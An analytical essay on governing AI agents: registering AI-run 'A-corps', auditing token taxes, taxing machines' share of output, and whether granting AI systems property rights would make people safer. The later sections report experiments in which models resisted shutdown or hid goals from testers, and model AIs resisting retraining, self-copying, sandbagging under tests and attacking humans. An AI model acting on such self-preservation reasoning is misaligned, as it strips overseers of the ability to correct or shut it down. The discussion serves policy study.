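A penalty works only if it reaches the right target. Arbel and colleagues give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. But if each twin is happy whenever either succeeds, Anna might confess to Betty's crimes and pass her savings to Betty before a court can seize them. A court should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, but it can't tell which case it faces by looking at them.

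Copies of an AI could be related in either way. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment in which models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when researchers told them that no other copy existed and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues read this as a sign that some models act as if their copies' survival counts as their own. This is weak evidence, because the warning might have had the same effect on a model that ignored its copies.

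Registration works for cars because a car stays one car for years. If a registered AI agent copies itself, both copies have an equal claim to its number. If it shares a job with another company's model, the two may act as one agent under two numbers. Its developer can also replace its weights and instructions bit by bit until nothing original is left. Many agents exist for only a few seconds. Registering the model instead doesn't help much, because one model can run as millions of separate agents with different instructions.

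### A company that AI runs

Arbel and colleagues would therefore register a company and let the AIs sort themselves out inside it. Their "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation, would work like this:

1. A human forms the company and discloses that they own it. A later sale of the company takes effect only once it is on the public record.
2. The company gets a unique number and a private digital key, and a public registry holds the matching key that lets anyone check its signature.
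3. The owner gives the private key to an AI manager, which can then spend the company's money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits.
4. The manager issues narrower digital permits to other AIs. One might be able to read emails, and another to spend up to $100.
5. Anyone dealing with these AIs checks the signature and the spending limit against the registry, which takes a fraction of a second.

Suppose the T-shirt agent works for an A-corp and a helper with a $100 permit orders $5,000 worth of blank shirts. The order fails the supplier's permit check, so there is no contract. If the helper had held a $5,000 permit, the company would owe the money even if its manager had never wanted the shirts. It couldn't blame a rogue helper, because the law would recognise only the company.

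The A-corp would pay for harm out of its own assets, and its human owner would normally lose only what they had invested. A court could still make the owner pay personally if the owner had ordered the wrongdoing, mixed the company's money with their own, or left the company underfunded. Arbel and colleagues would consider unlimited liability if these rules proved too weak.

They expect thick identity to emerge because every AI with a goal needs money and computing power to pursue it. If a manager gives full control to an AI with different goals, that AI will spend the company's money on them. An AI told to book a flight to Istanbul might let a copy that prefers Copenhagen look up taxi fares, but it wouldn't let the copy buy the tickets. Companies whose managers choose badly will run out of money. Those that survive should each behave like a single agent, which a fine can deter.

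The thin half of this proposal, a register of owners and keys, is convincing because it would help investigators whatever AI agents turn out to be. The thick half is much more speculative. An agent built to finish one task by Friday loses nothing if its company goes bankrupt the following Monday. Arbel and colleagues also concede that the human owner can take all the profits, though they hope owners will let a successful AI spend some of the money on its own goals. If owners don't, a fine mainly costs the owner money, so it deters the human rather than the AI.

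A fraudster could also pay someone to pose as the owner, or abandon one A-corp after a crime and start another. Arbel and colleagues list such identity-switching as a problem, but their main answer is that registering and funding each new company costs money. That expense would slow down an honest business more than a profitable fraud.

They accept that voluntary registration wouldn't be enough. A pedestrian doesn't choose which AI-driven car hits her, and some buyers prefer not to know who they are dealing with. The law would have to require agents to carry credentials and businesses to check them, perhaps starting with finance and health care. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the same three scholars criticize Argentina's bill on automated companies for lacking such a registry. Ohio's H.B. 469 would rule out the A-corp because it bars AI managers.

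### Checking the token count

A token tax doesn't require anyone to tell agents apart, but someone has to count the tokens. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) would give this job to the cloud companies that rent computers to AI developers, and they propose a three-stage audit.

1. The cloud company keeps its own log of the tokens each model processes, and the tax office compares it with the developer's figures.
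2. If that fails, the developer pays a standard charge based on average use. Suppose a type of model averages 1,000 tokens per answer and its developer reports 300. The tax office would charge for 1,000.
3. If the standard charge fails too, the developer has to show outside auditors how the model generated its answers.

The cloud company would have to record usage in detail without exposing what customers wrote. The developer would have to supply data on typical use, broken down by model and language, since the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others. In the last stage, the developer would also have to reveal trade secrets.

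A developer could cheat by reporting the lowest possible token count, since the same text can be split into tokens in more than one valid way. It could also pass off one model as another, or leave out the hidden tokens that a model uses to reason before it answers. Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody has yet solved the first two stages, so for now only the most intrusive one would work. It is therefore odd that they rate the token tax highly for ease of auditing.

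The audit also relies on the cloud company being independent. Google runs its own models in its own data centres, so it would be checking itself. Irwin and colleagues would place both sets of duties on such a company.

A government could avoid much of the difficulty of counting tokens by taxing sales. For example, a 10% tax on $1 of tokens is 10 cents, which an inspector could calculate from the invoice, and the customer also has a copy. Counting tokens matters more when the tax depends on their market value, as it does in one of the two calculations in Representative Casar's bill. The other calculation, based on revenue, would be much easier to enforce.

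A tax on computing operations would also be easier to audit. But a developer that found a way to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the computation would owe half the tax.

### Working out a machine's share

Taxing what an AI contributes to a product is harder than taxing its use. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "activity passport" for every AI agent or robot above a certain size. It would record the machine's owner, location, type of task, energy use, output, safety rating and the model it runs on. The owner would owe the tax, and the machine would have no rights or duties.

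A second record would divide the value of each job among human workers, AI, robots, data and other capital. Syed and colleagues describe a delivery firm that has cut its staff from 100 to 30 and now produces $1 million of value a month. They attribute 25% of this to AI and 30% to robots, or $550,000. The firm subtracts $50,000 in running costs and pays 12.6% of the remaining $500,000, or $63,000. The rate rises when a firm displaces workers and falls when it retrains them.

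These shares are invented for the example, and the main difficulty is working out the real ones. One method Syed and colleagues suggest is the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every possible order of joining. Suppose a courier alone would earn a firm $60 a day, the dispatch software alone would earn nothing, and together they would earn $100. The software adds $40 if it joins second and nothing if it joins first, so its share is the average, $20.

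But if the firm claims that the courier alone would have earned $80, the software's share falls to $10 and the tax on it halves. Nobody can observe what the courier would have earned that day without the software. The firm could run tests, but it would have an incentive to design them in its own favour.

Firms would have to supply continuous data on tasks, energy and output. Syed and colleagues warn that firms might send false data, or claim that software helps workers when it has replaced them. They report that simulations favoured their system but give no figures. The passport looks practical for large robots and commercial agents, since it mostly records facts a firm already knows. The division of value doesn't yet look reliable enough to base a tax on.

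### Moving out of reach

An owner who dislikes one country's rules can send a model's weights to another country in a few hours. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect tax havens to flourish unless governments cooperate, because capital moves far more easily than workers. Countries may also compete to attract AI companies. If Argentina passes its bill, a company that relied on AI in ways Ohio forbids could register there and seek customers in Ohio.

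Powerful countries can pressure others. When European governments taxed digital services, the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin and colleagues expect similar threats over token taxes and suggest that countries act in groups, as the EU does.

Open-weight models are the hardest to control because a developer can't take back the weights after publishing them. People can run smaller open models on a computer that uses less power than a kettle, with no cloud company keeping a log. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, and perhaps chips whose past use can be verified. These measures could reveal a hidden data centre but would probably miss a single computer in someone's home.

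Governments have a much better hold on large systems, which need things that are difficult to hide or move.

| Point of control | What a government can do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | License exports and register large buyers | Smuggled chips and ordinary computers |
| Data centres | Inspect them and order a system to stop | Copies running abroad |
| Land and electricity | Tax the site and meter the power | Small systems |
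| Banks | Refuse accounts with no known human behind them, and freeze money | Bitcoin, and people who lend their names |
| Market access | Tax or ban sales to local customers | Firms that run their own models |

Market access is probably the most useful of these for raising money. Since 2003, the EU has required foreign sellers of digital services to charge EU consumers value added tax, wherever the sellers keep their servers. Arbel and colleagues would likewise use access to American customers and computing power to stop A-corps from moving to countries with lax rules.

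A government could tax land and electricity, since land can't leave the country and utilities already meter electricity. But Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5% of all income, so taxing them wouldn't replace much of the revenue from taxes on wages. They also discuss a plan to auction permits for building computing capacity and robots. A company would have to pay before it built anything, which would leave it fewer chances to hide the income later.

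Chip controls are useful, but some chips still get past them. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and prosecutors have since charged several people with smuggling them.

### The easiest and hardest limits to enforce

Denying legal rights is the easiest limit to enforce, because officials only have to refuse to recognize them. A judge can dismiss an AI's lawsuit and a land registry can reject its application without knowing where the AI runs. It is much harder to stop an AI from exercising the same rights through a human who approves whatever it suggests.

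To limit earnings, a government can tax a large developer's sales with the methods it uses on other companies, and the T-shirt operator already owes income tax on her profits. But if income from AI work were taxed at a higher rate, she could say that she had designed the shirts herself. The tax office would have to disprove such claims from thousands of small businesses.

Among limits on an AI system's existence, suspension is fairly easy to enforce if the system is large, while deletion is nearly impossible to enforce. A court can order a data centre to switch off a system that needs thousands of chips, and inspectors can check that it has stopped. They can't check that a company has deleted every copy, because one copy would fit on a few hard drives.

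A ban on conscious machines would be the hardest limit to enforce, because inspectors would have no agreed test for consciousness, even with full access to a machine's weights.

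## Would restricting artificial beings make people safer?

Restrictions make people safer as long as they keep an AI system under control, but they could backfire if a capable system had nothing to lose by fighting. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that people would be safer if such systems could own property, make contracts and sue. Others who fear the same danger think rights would make it worse. Both sides rely mostly on argument, because no government has given a machine these rights and the systems in question don't exist yet.

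### Why each side might strike first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider AI systems that can plan far ahead and predict how people will react, and whose goals differ at least partly from their owners'. These systems are powerful enough that they might escape human control, but fighting humans would still be risky for them. They don't have to be conscious or hate anyone.

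An owner who discovers that a system has its own goals will want to retrain or replace it. Either would prevent the system from achieving those goals, so it has a reason to resist. The police and courts would side with the owner, because the system is the owner's property. If the system killed only an executive who ordered its shutdown, everyone else would try to destroy it. Each side therefore has a reason to disable the other permanently.

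Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game between humans and an AI, in which each can attack or ignore the other. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each by ignoring each other. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, which means it is the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by switching alone.

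The model's result depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size. That order rests on the assumptions that striking first brings a large advantage and that war destroys a lot of what both sides want. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce other games, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. The model shows what would follow if humans and AIs were in a prisoner's dilemma, but it is not evidence that they would be in one.

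Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help in this game. It already expects its owner to delete it, so it has no reason to fear a fine.

### Why a ban on deletion might not be enough

A legislature could ban owners from deleting an AI or changing its goals, but still let them make it work for them all day. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that obeys under this law gets a payoff of 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get by attacking. Its human owners get 3,500 by exploiting it, more than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring it. Because both sides do better this way, the example does not end in war.

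This peace is fragile. It requires a split that gives the AI more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, so there has to be more than 4,000 to share. If war were more destructive, and a successful surprise attack brought in only 3,999 instead of 5,000, no split would work. The peace also depends on people continuing to exploit the AI. If they left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise. Every protection for the AI leaves its owner worse off in some way, so owners will want the law repealed. If AIs are becoming stronger each year, humans may also prefer to attack while they can still win.

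### How trade could keep the peace

Humans and AIs couldn't simply sign a peace treaty, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on ordinary contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power that it can use as it likes. If the customer doesn't provide the computing power, the AI can sue.

An AI would need property rights so that nobody could confiscate its pay, and a right to sue people who harm it so that they couldn't force it to work for nothing by threatening to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized its prisoners' assets and used them to find more victims. The Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent, and foreigners became reluctant to trade with Portuguese merchants because they couldn't recover their money from a merchant in prison.

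Suppose each contract is worth 3 to each side, and a successful attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker. An attack can happen only once, but the two sides can keep making contracts. After 1,667 contracts, each side has gained 5,001, so two sides that expect to make more contracts than that do better by staying at peace.

Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds of trade. That isn't always true. If a player values each round δ times as much as the one before, endless trade is worth

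3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one contract a day, an AI that valued next year's gains at less than about 80% of this year's would do better to attack, however long trade could last. By the same calculation, even a perfectly patient AI would do better to attack if the chance of trade breaking down were more than 1 in 1,667 each day. Larger contracts would make peace easier to sustain.

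A known end date is a more serious problem. Both sides would attack in the last round, since they would have no future trade to lose. Each would expect this and attack a round earlier, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. Salib and Goldstein accept that the number of rounds has to be open-ended. They also give a three-round example in which cooperating is better than attacking, where trade is worth 4 a round and a successful attack is worth 10. But the example works only because an attacker's total is always 10, whenever it attacks. If an AI kept the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds and attacked in the third, it would have 18, compared with 12 for cooperating.

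Even with open-ended trade, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a player that expects an attack still does best by attacking. If trade is worth 5,001 to the AI, it should trade only if it thinks humans are at least 99.9% likely to do the same. That threshold falls to 50% if trade is worth 6,000, and to 10% if it is worth 14,000. Rights are therefore much more likely to keep the peace if the gains from trade are very large.

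There is some evidence that trade discourages violence among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. But Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other before they went to war in 1914.

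There is much less evidence about machines. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which AI models hid their goals from testers or resisted attempts to change them. These experiments support their account of how a conflict might start, but they don't show that the models would have behaved better if they had owned something.

### Would an AI trust the courts?

When Salib discussed the argument in *44*, an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk, Filan suggested that reputation might protect the AI even without courts. Filan's phone had recently been stolen in Britain, and the law was little use to him because going back to deal with the theft would have cost more than the phone. Salib replied that reputation works best in small communities where people deal with each other repeatedly, and that large deals between strangers need courts as well.

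A right to sue would help only if the AI expected judges and legislators to keep respecting it. A capable AI would presumably have read about past cases that give it reason to doubt this. Virginia's courts let owners take a slave's payment for his freedom and then refuse to free him, and the United States government lost the records of money it held for Native Americans.

Heavy taxation could also make the AI's property rights worthless. Salib and Goldstein reply that governments rarely tax foreign companies or resident foreigners this heavily, though they often can't vote either, because it would destroy the gains from trading with them. This is true of most governments today, but a government that needs cash this year may not care about trade twenty years from now. Henry III ruined England's Jewish lenders with taxes even though he depended on their money.

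In the simple version of the game, a 50% tax on the AI's gains would leave it with 1.5 from each contract, so it would need 3,334 contracts to gain more from trade than from an attack. A 90% tax would raise this to 16,667. A very patient AI might still keep the peace, but a less patient one wouldn't. Korinek and Lockwood's harvest tax would be safer than a sudden levy, because the AI can predict it and its capital can keep growing.

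Competition could reduce AIs' gains from trade as much as tax could. If thousands of AIs offer the same work, Hanson's argument implies that its price will fall to their running costs. Their customers would then get nearly all the gains from trade, and the AIs would have little reason to protect it. Salib and Goldstein avoid this problem by treating all AIs as one player. They think this may be realistic for the first very capable AI, whose copies could share goals and act together.

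### What if AIs do everything better?

Trade can keep the peace only while people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think AIs will probably become better than humans at every job AIs care about. But they argue that people could still find work because of comparative advantage, which means giving up less to do a job than someone else would.

In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is faster, but half an hour of her time is worth $500, so she hires Betty.

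An AI could copy itself, so it wouldn't be short of time as Alice is, but it might be short of chips. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that cares most about finding prime numbers, of which there are infinitely many. Any chip it uses to steer a maintenance robot isn't finding primes. It may therefore prefer to have people look after its servers, perhaps in exchange for the formula for a vaccine.

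Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people could live on the pay. Suppose a person takes an hour to clean a rack of servers, and a robot could do it using six minutes of chip time. If an hour of chip time is worth $500 to the AI, it will pay up to $50 for the job, but if an hour is worth $20, it will pay at most $2. Salib and Goldstein expect more capable AIs to put a higher value on their chip time, which would raise the wage. But a more capable AI should also need less chip time to clean the rack. If the value of an hour doubled from $500 and the job took half as much chip time, the AI would still pay at most $50.

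Filan raised the problem of low wages with Salib, and added that explaining a job to a human might take a very advanced AI more effort than doing the job. Salib agreed that both could happen and said he wanted to know more about which outcomes were likely.

The result also depends on which resource the AI is short of. If it is short of advanced chips, hiring people would free chips for other uses, because people don't need them to survive. But people do need energy, so if the AI is short of energy, keeping workers alive uses up the resource it lacks. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then do better to seize the power supply and let people starve. Epoch AI expects land and energy to be the main limits on production in the long run, which would be the dangerous case. Salib and Goldstein reply that a powerful AI might build fusion reactors, after which it could be short of chips again.

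If both sides can see that AIs will soon no longer need people, the end-date problem returns, because humans would want to strike before that happened and the AIs would want to strike before the humans did. Salib told Filan that people should be "medium worried" about this. He pointed out that the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources but finds it cheaper to buy its coffee. A stronger party might keep trading for the same reason, but only while the weaker party has something worth buying.

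Salib said it mattered a lot that neither side found it obvious that trade would run out. Filan joked that people should then avoid researching the question, or at least not tell the AI the answer. This uncertainty is an awkward basis for a safety policy, since good economic research could remove it.

### Would property pay for a takeover?

An AI that can earn money can buy weapons, political influence or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein answer that being able to win a war isn't enough to make war worthwhile. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of everything, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would get 40% on average, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave each more than 40%.

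By the same arithmetic, people fare worse if the AI uses its property to become stronger. With a 90% chance of winning a war, it would expect to end up with 72% of the total, and humans would expect 8%. A peaceful split would still be possible, but people would get at most 28%. An AI that was certain to win without destroying anything would have no reason to share.

Salib and Goldstein concede that rights could make people less safe if a moderately powerful AI used them to become powerful enough to do without humans. They still expect rights to reduce the danger overall. In their model, an AI without rights attacks anyway, so rights can at worst delay the war. This argument depends on the model correctly predicting what an AI without rights would do. If owners could safely control the AI for another ten years while researchers learnt to correct its goals, giving it property would endanger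 an existing peace.

People could also make war more damaging for the AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple production of advanced chips if an AI tried to take over. This would hurt the AI more than it would hurt people, who do most of their computing on ordinary hardware. An off-switch that worked only some of the time would also help, because the AI would risk losing everything by attacking.

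### The case against AI rights

Alexander and Simon report that Harari, Mustafa Suleyman (a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind) and the physicist Max Tegmark share Bengio's fear that AI rights would make it harder to switch off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon also cite the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which was coordinated by Tegmark and led by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI.

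A serious objection to Salib and Goldstein's plan is that letting AIs sue could delay an emergency shutdown. If engineers discover that their company's AI is copying itself to outside servers, and the AI is property, they can switch it off at once. If it can sue for wrongful destruction, they may call the company's lawyers first, and the copying could finish while they wait. A law could allow emergency shutdowns, but the AI would have to trust its owner not to call every shutdown an emergency.

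Rights could also give AIs power without violence. Harari complained that Milei's automated companies could own assets and hire people with no human answerable for them. An AI with its own money could do the same and become very hard to do without. Salib and Goldstein consider the danger that people might be unable to take rights back, but expect people to unite against AIs after a frightening attack. This seems optimistic, because many people might depend on AIs for their wages by then, and the first serious attack might succeed.

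Alexander and Simon reply that critics should compare rights with the real alternative, in which an AI without rights takes less paperwork to switch off but may resist if it expects deletion. They liken shutting down an AI with rights to arresting a cooperative suspect, and shutting down one without rights to defusing a minefield in a hailstorm. This comparison is fair only if rights make the AI cooperative. Their proposed off-switch would suspend an AI without deleting it, and a board could then order retraining. In Salib and Goldstein's game, both shutdown and retraining count as attacks, so an AI determined to pursue its present goals might resist the board as strongly as it would resist an owner.

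The two pairs also disagree about which rights would prevent conflict. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be deleted is too fragile without trade. Alexander and Simon suspect that property and contracts won't be enough in a dispute over an AI's survival, and that cooperation may be reliably worthwhile only if AIs have rights that no government can revoke. If both criticisms are right, a government would have to grant both property rights and permanent protection from deletion, which is much more than Bengio and the others are likely to accept.

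### Limited rights, or no such machines

Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs every right people have. They think rights to privacy, to copy themselves and to improve their own abilities would all make humans less safe. They make no firm recommendation about political rights such as voting.

They would also attach duties to any rights an AI had. It might have to record how it used its computing power, give regulators copies of its weights, and avoid buying weapons or improving itself without human supervision. Courts would base penalties on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, even if the violation hadn't harmed anyone yet. An AI with money and contracts would have something to lose, so these penalties could deter it. But the government would have to detect the violations, and an AI could pay people to help hide them.

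Rights that a government can withdraw are safer for people if something goes wrong, but an AI has less reason to rely on them. If a legislature can cancel its property rights overnight, the AI can't count on being able to trade for the next twenty years. A government could reduce this problem by allowing withdrawal only after a court found a serious violation. The AI would then know how to keep its property, though it would still have to trust the court.

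Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant AIs rights early, as soon as AIs can use them without making foolish deals. They compare today's systems to children, who can cancel their contracts in most American states. People who shared gains with an AI they could exploit would be giving something up, so more powerful AIs might later take the sharing as a sign of good faith. Granting rights early would also be risky, because people would give up some control before they knew whether AIs would respond as their model predicts.

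A smaller step would be to let a developer put money in a trust, which human trustees would spend on an AI's goals if the AI kept to an agreement. The trustees could sue if the developer broke its promise, so the AI wouldn't need to be a legal person. Researchers could then test whether such offers changed how AI systems behaved, although a system might behave well only because it detected that it was being tested.

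Governments could also try to stop anyone from building AIs that raise these questions. Salib and Goldstein say that a ban on capable AIs with conflicting goals might be wise, but they doubt it is feasible, partly because countries are competing. Alexander and Simon say that a ban may well be "Plan A" and offer their work on rights as a Plan B.

A ban meant to protect people would cover different machines from the ban on artificial suffering that Metzinger proposed, because an AI could be dangerous without suffering or suffer without being dangerous. Both bans would be hard to enforce, but limits on very large data centres could at least slow the development of the most powerful systems. If a country built such a system anyway, it would probably begin as somebody's property, and Salib and Goldstein expect humans and AIs to attack each other under that arrangement.
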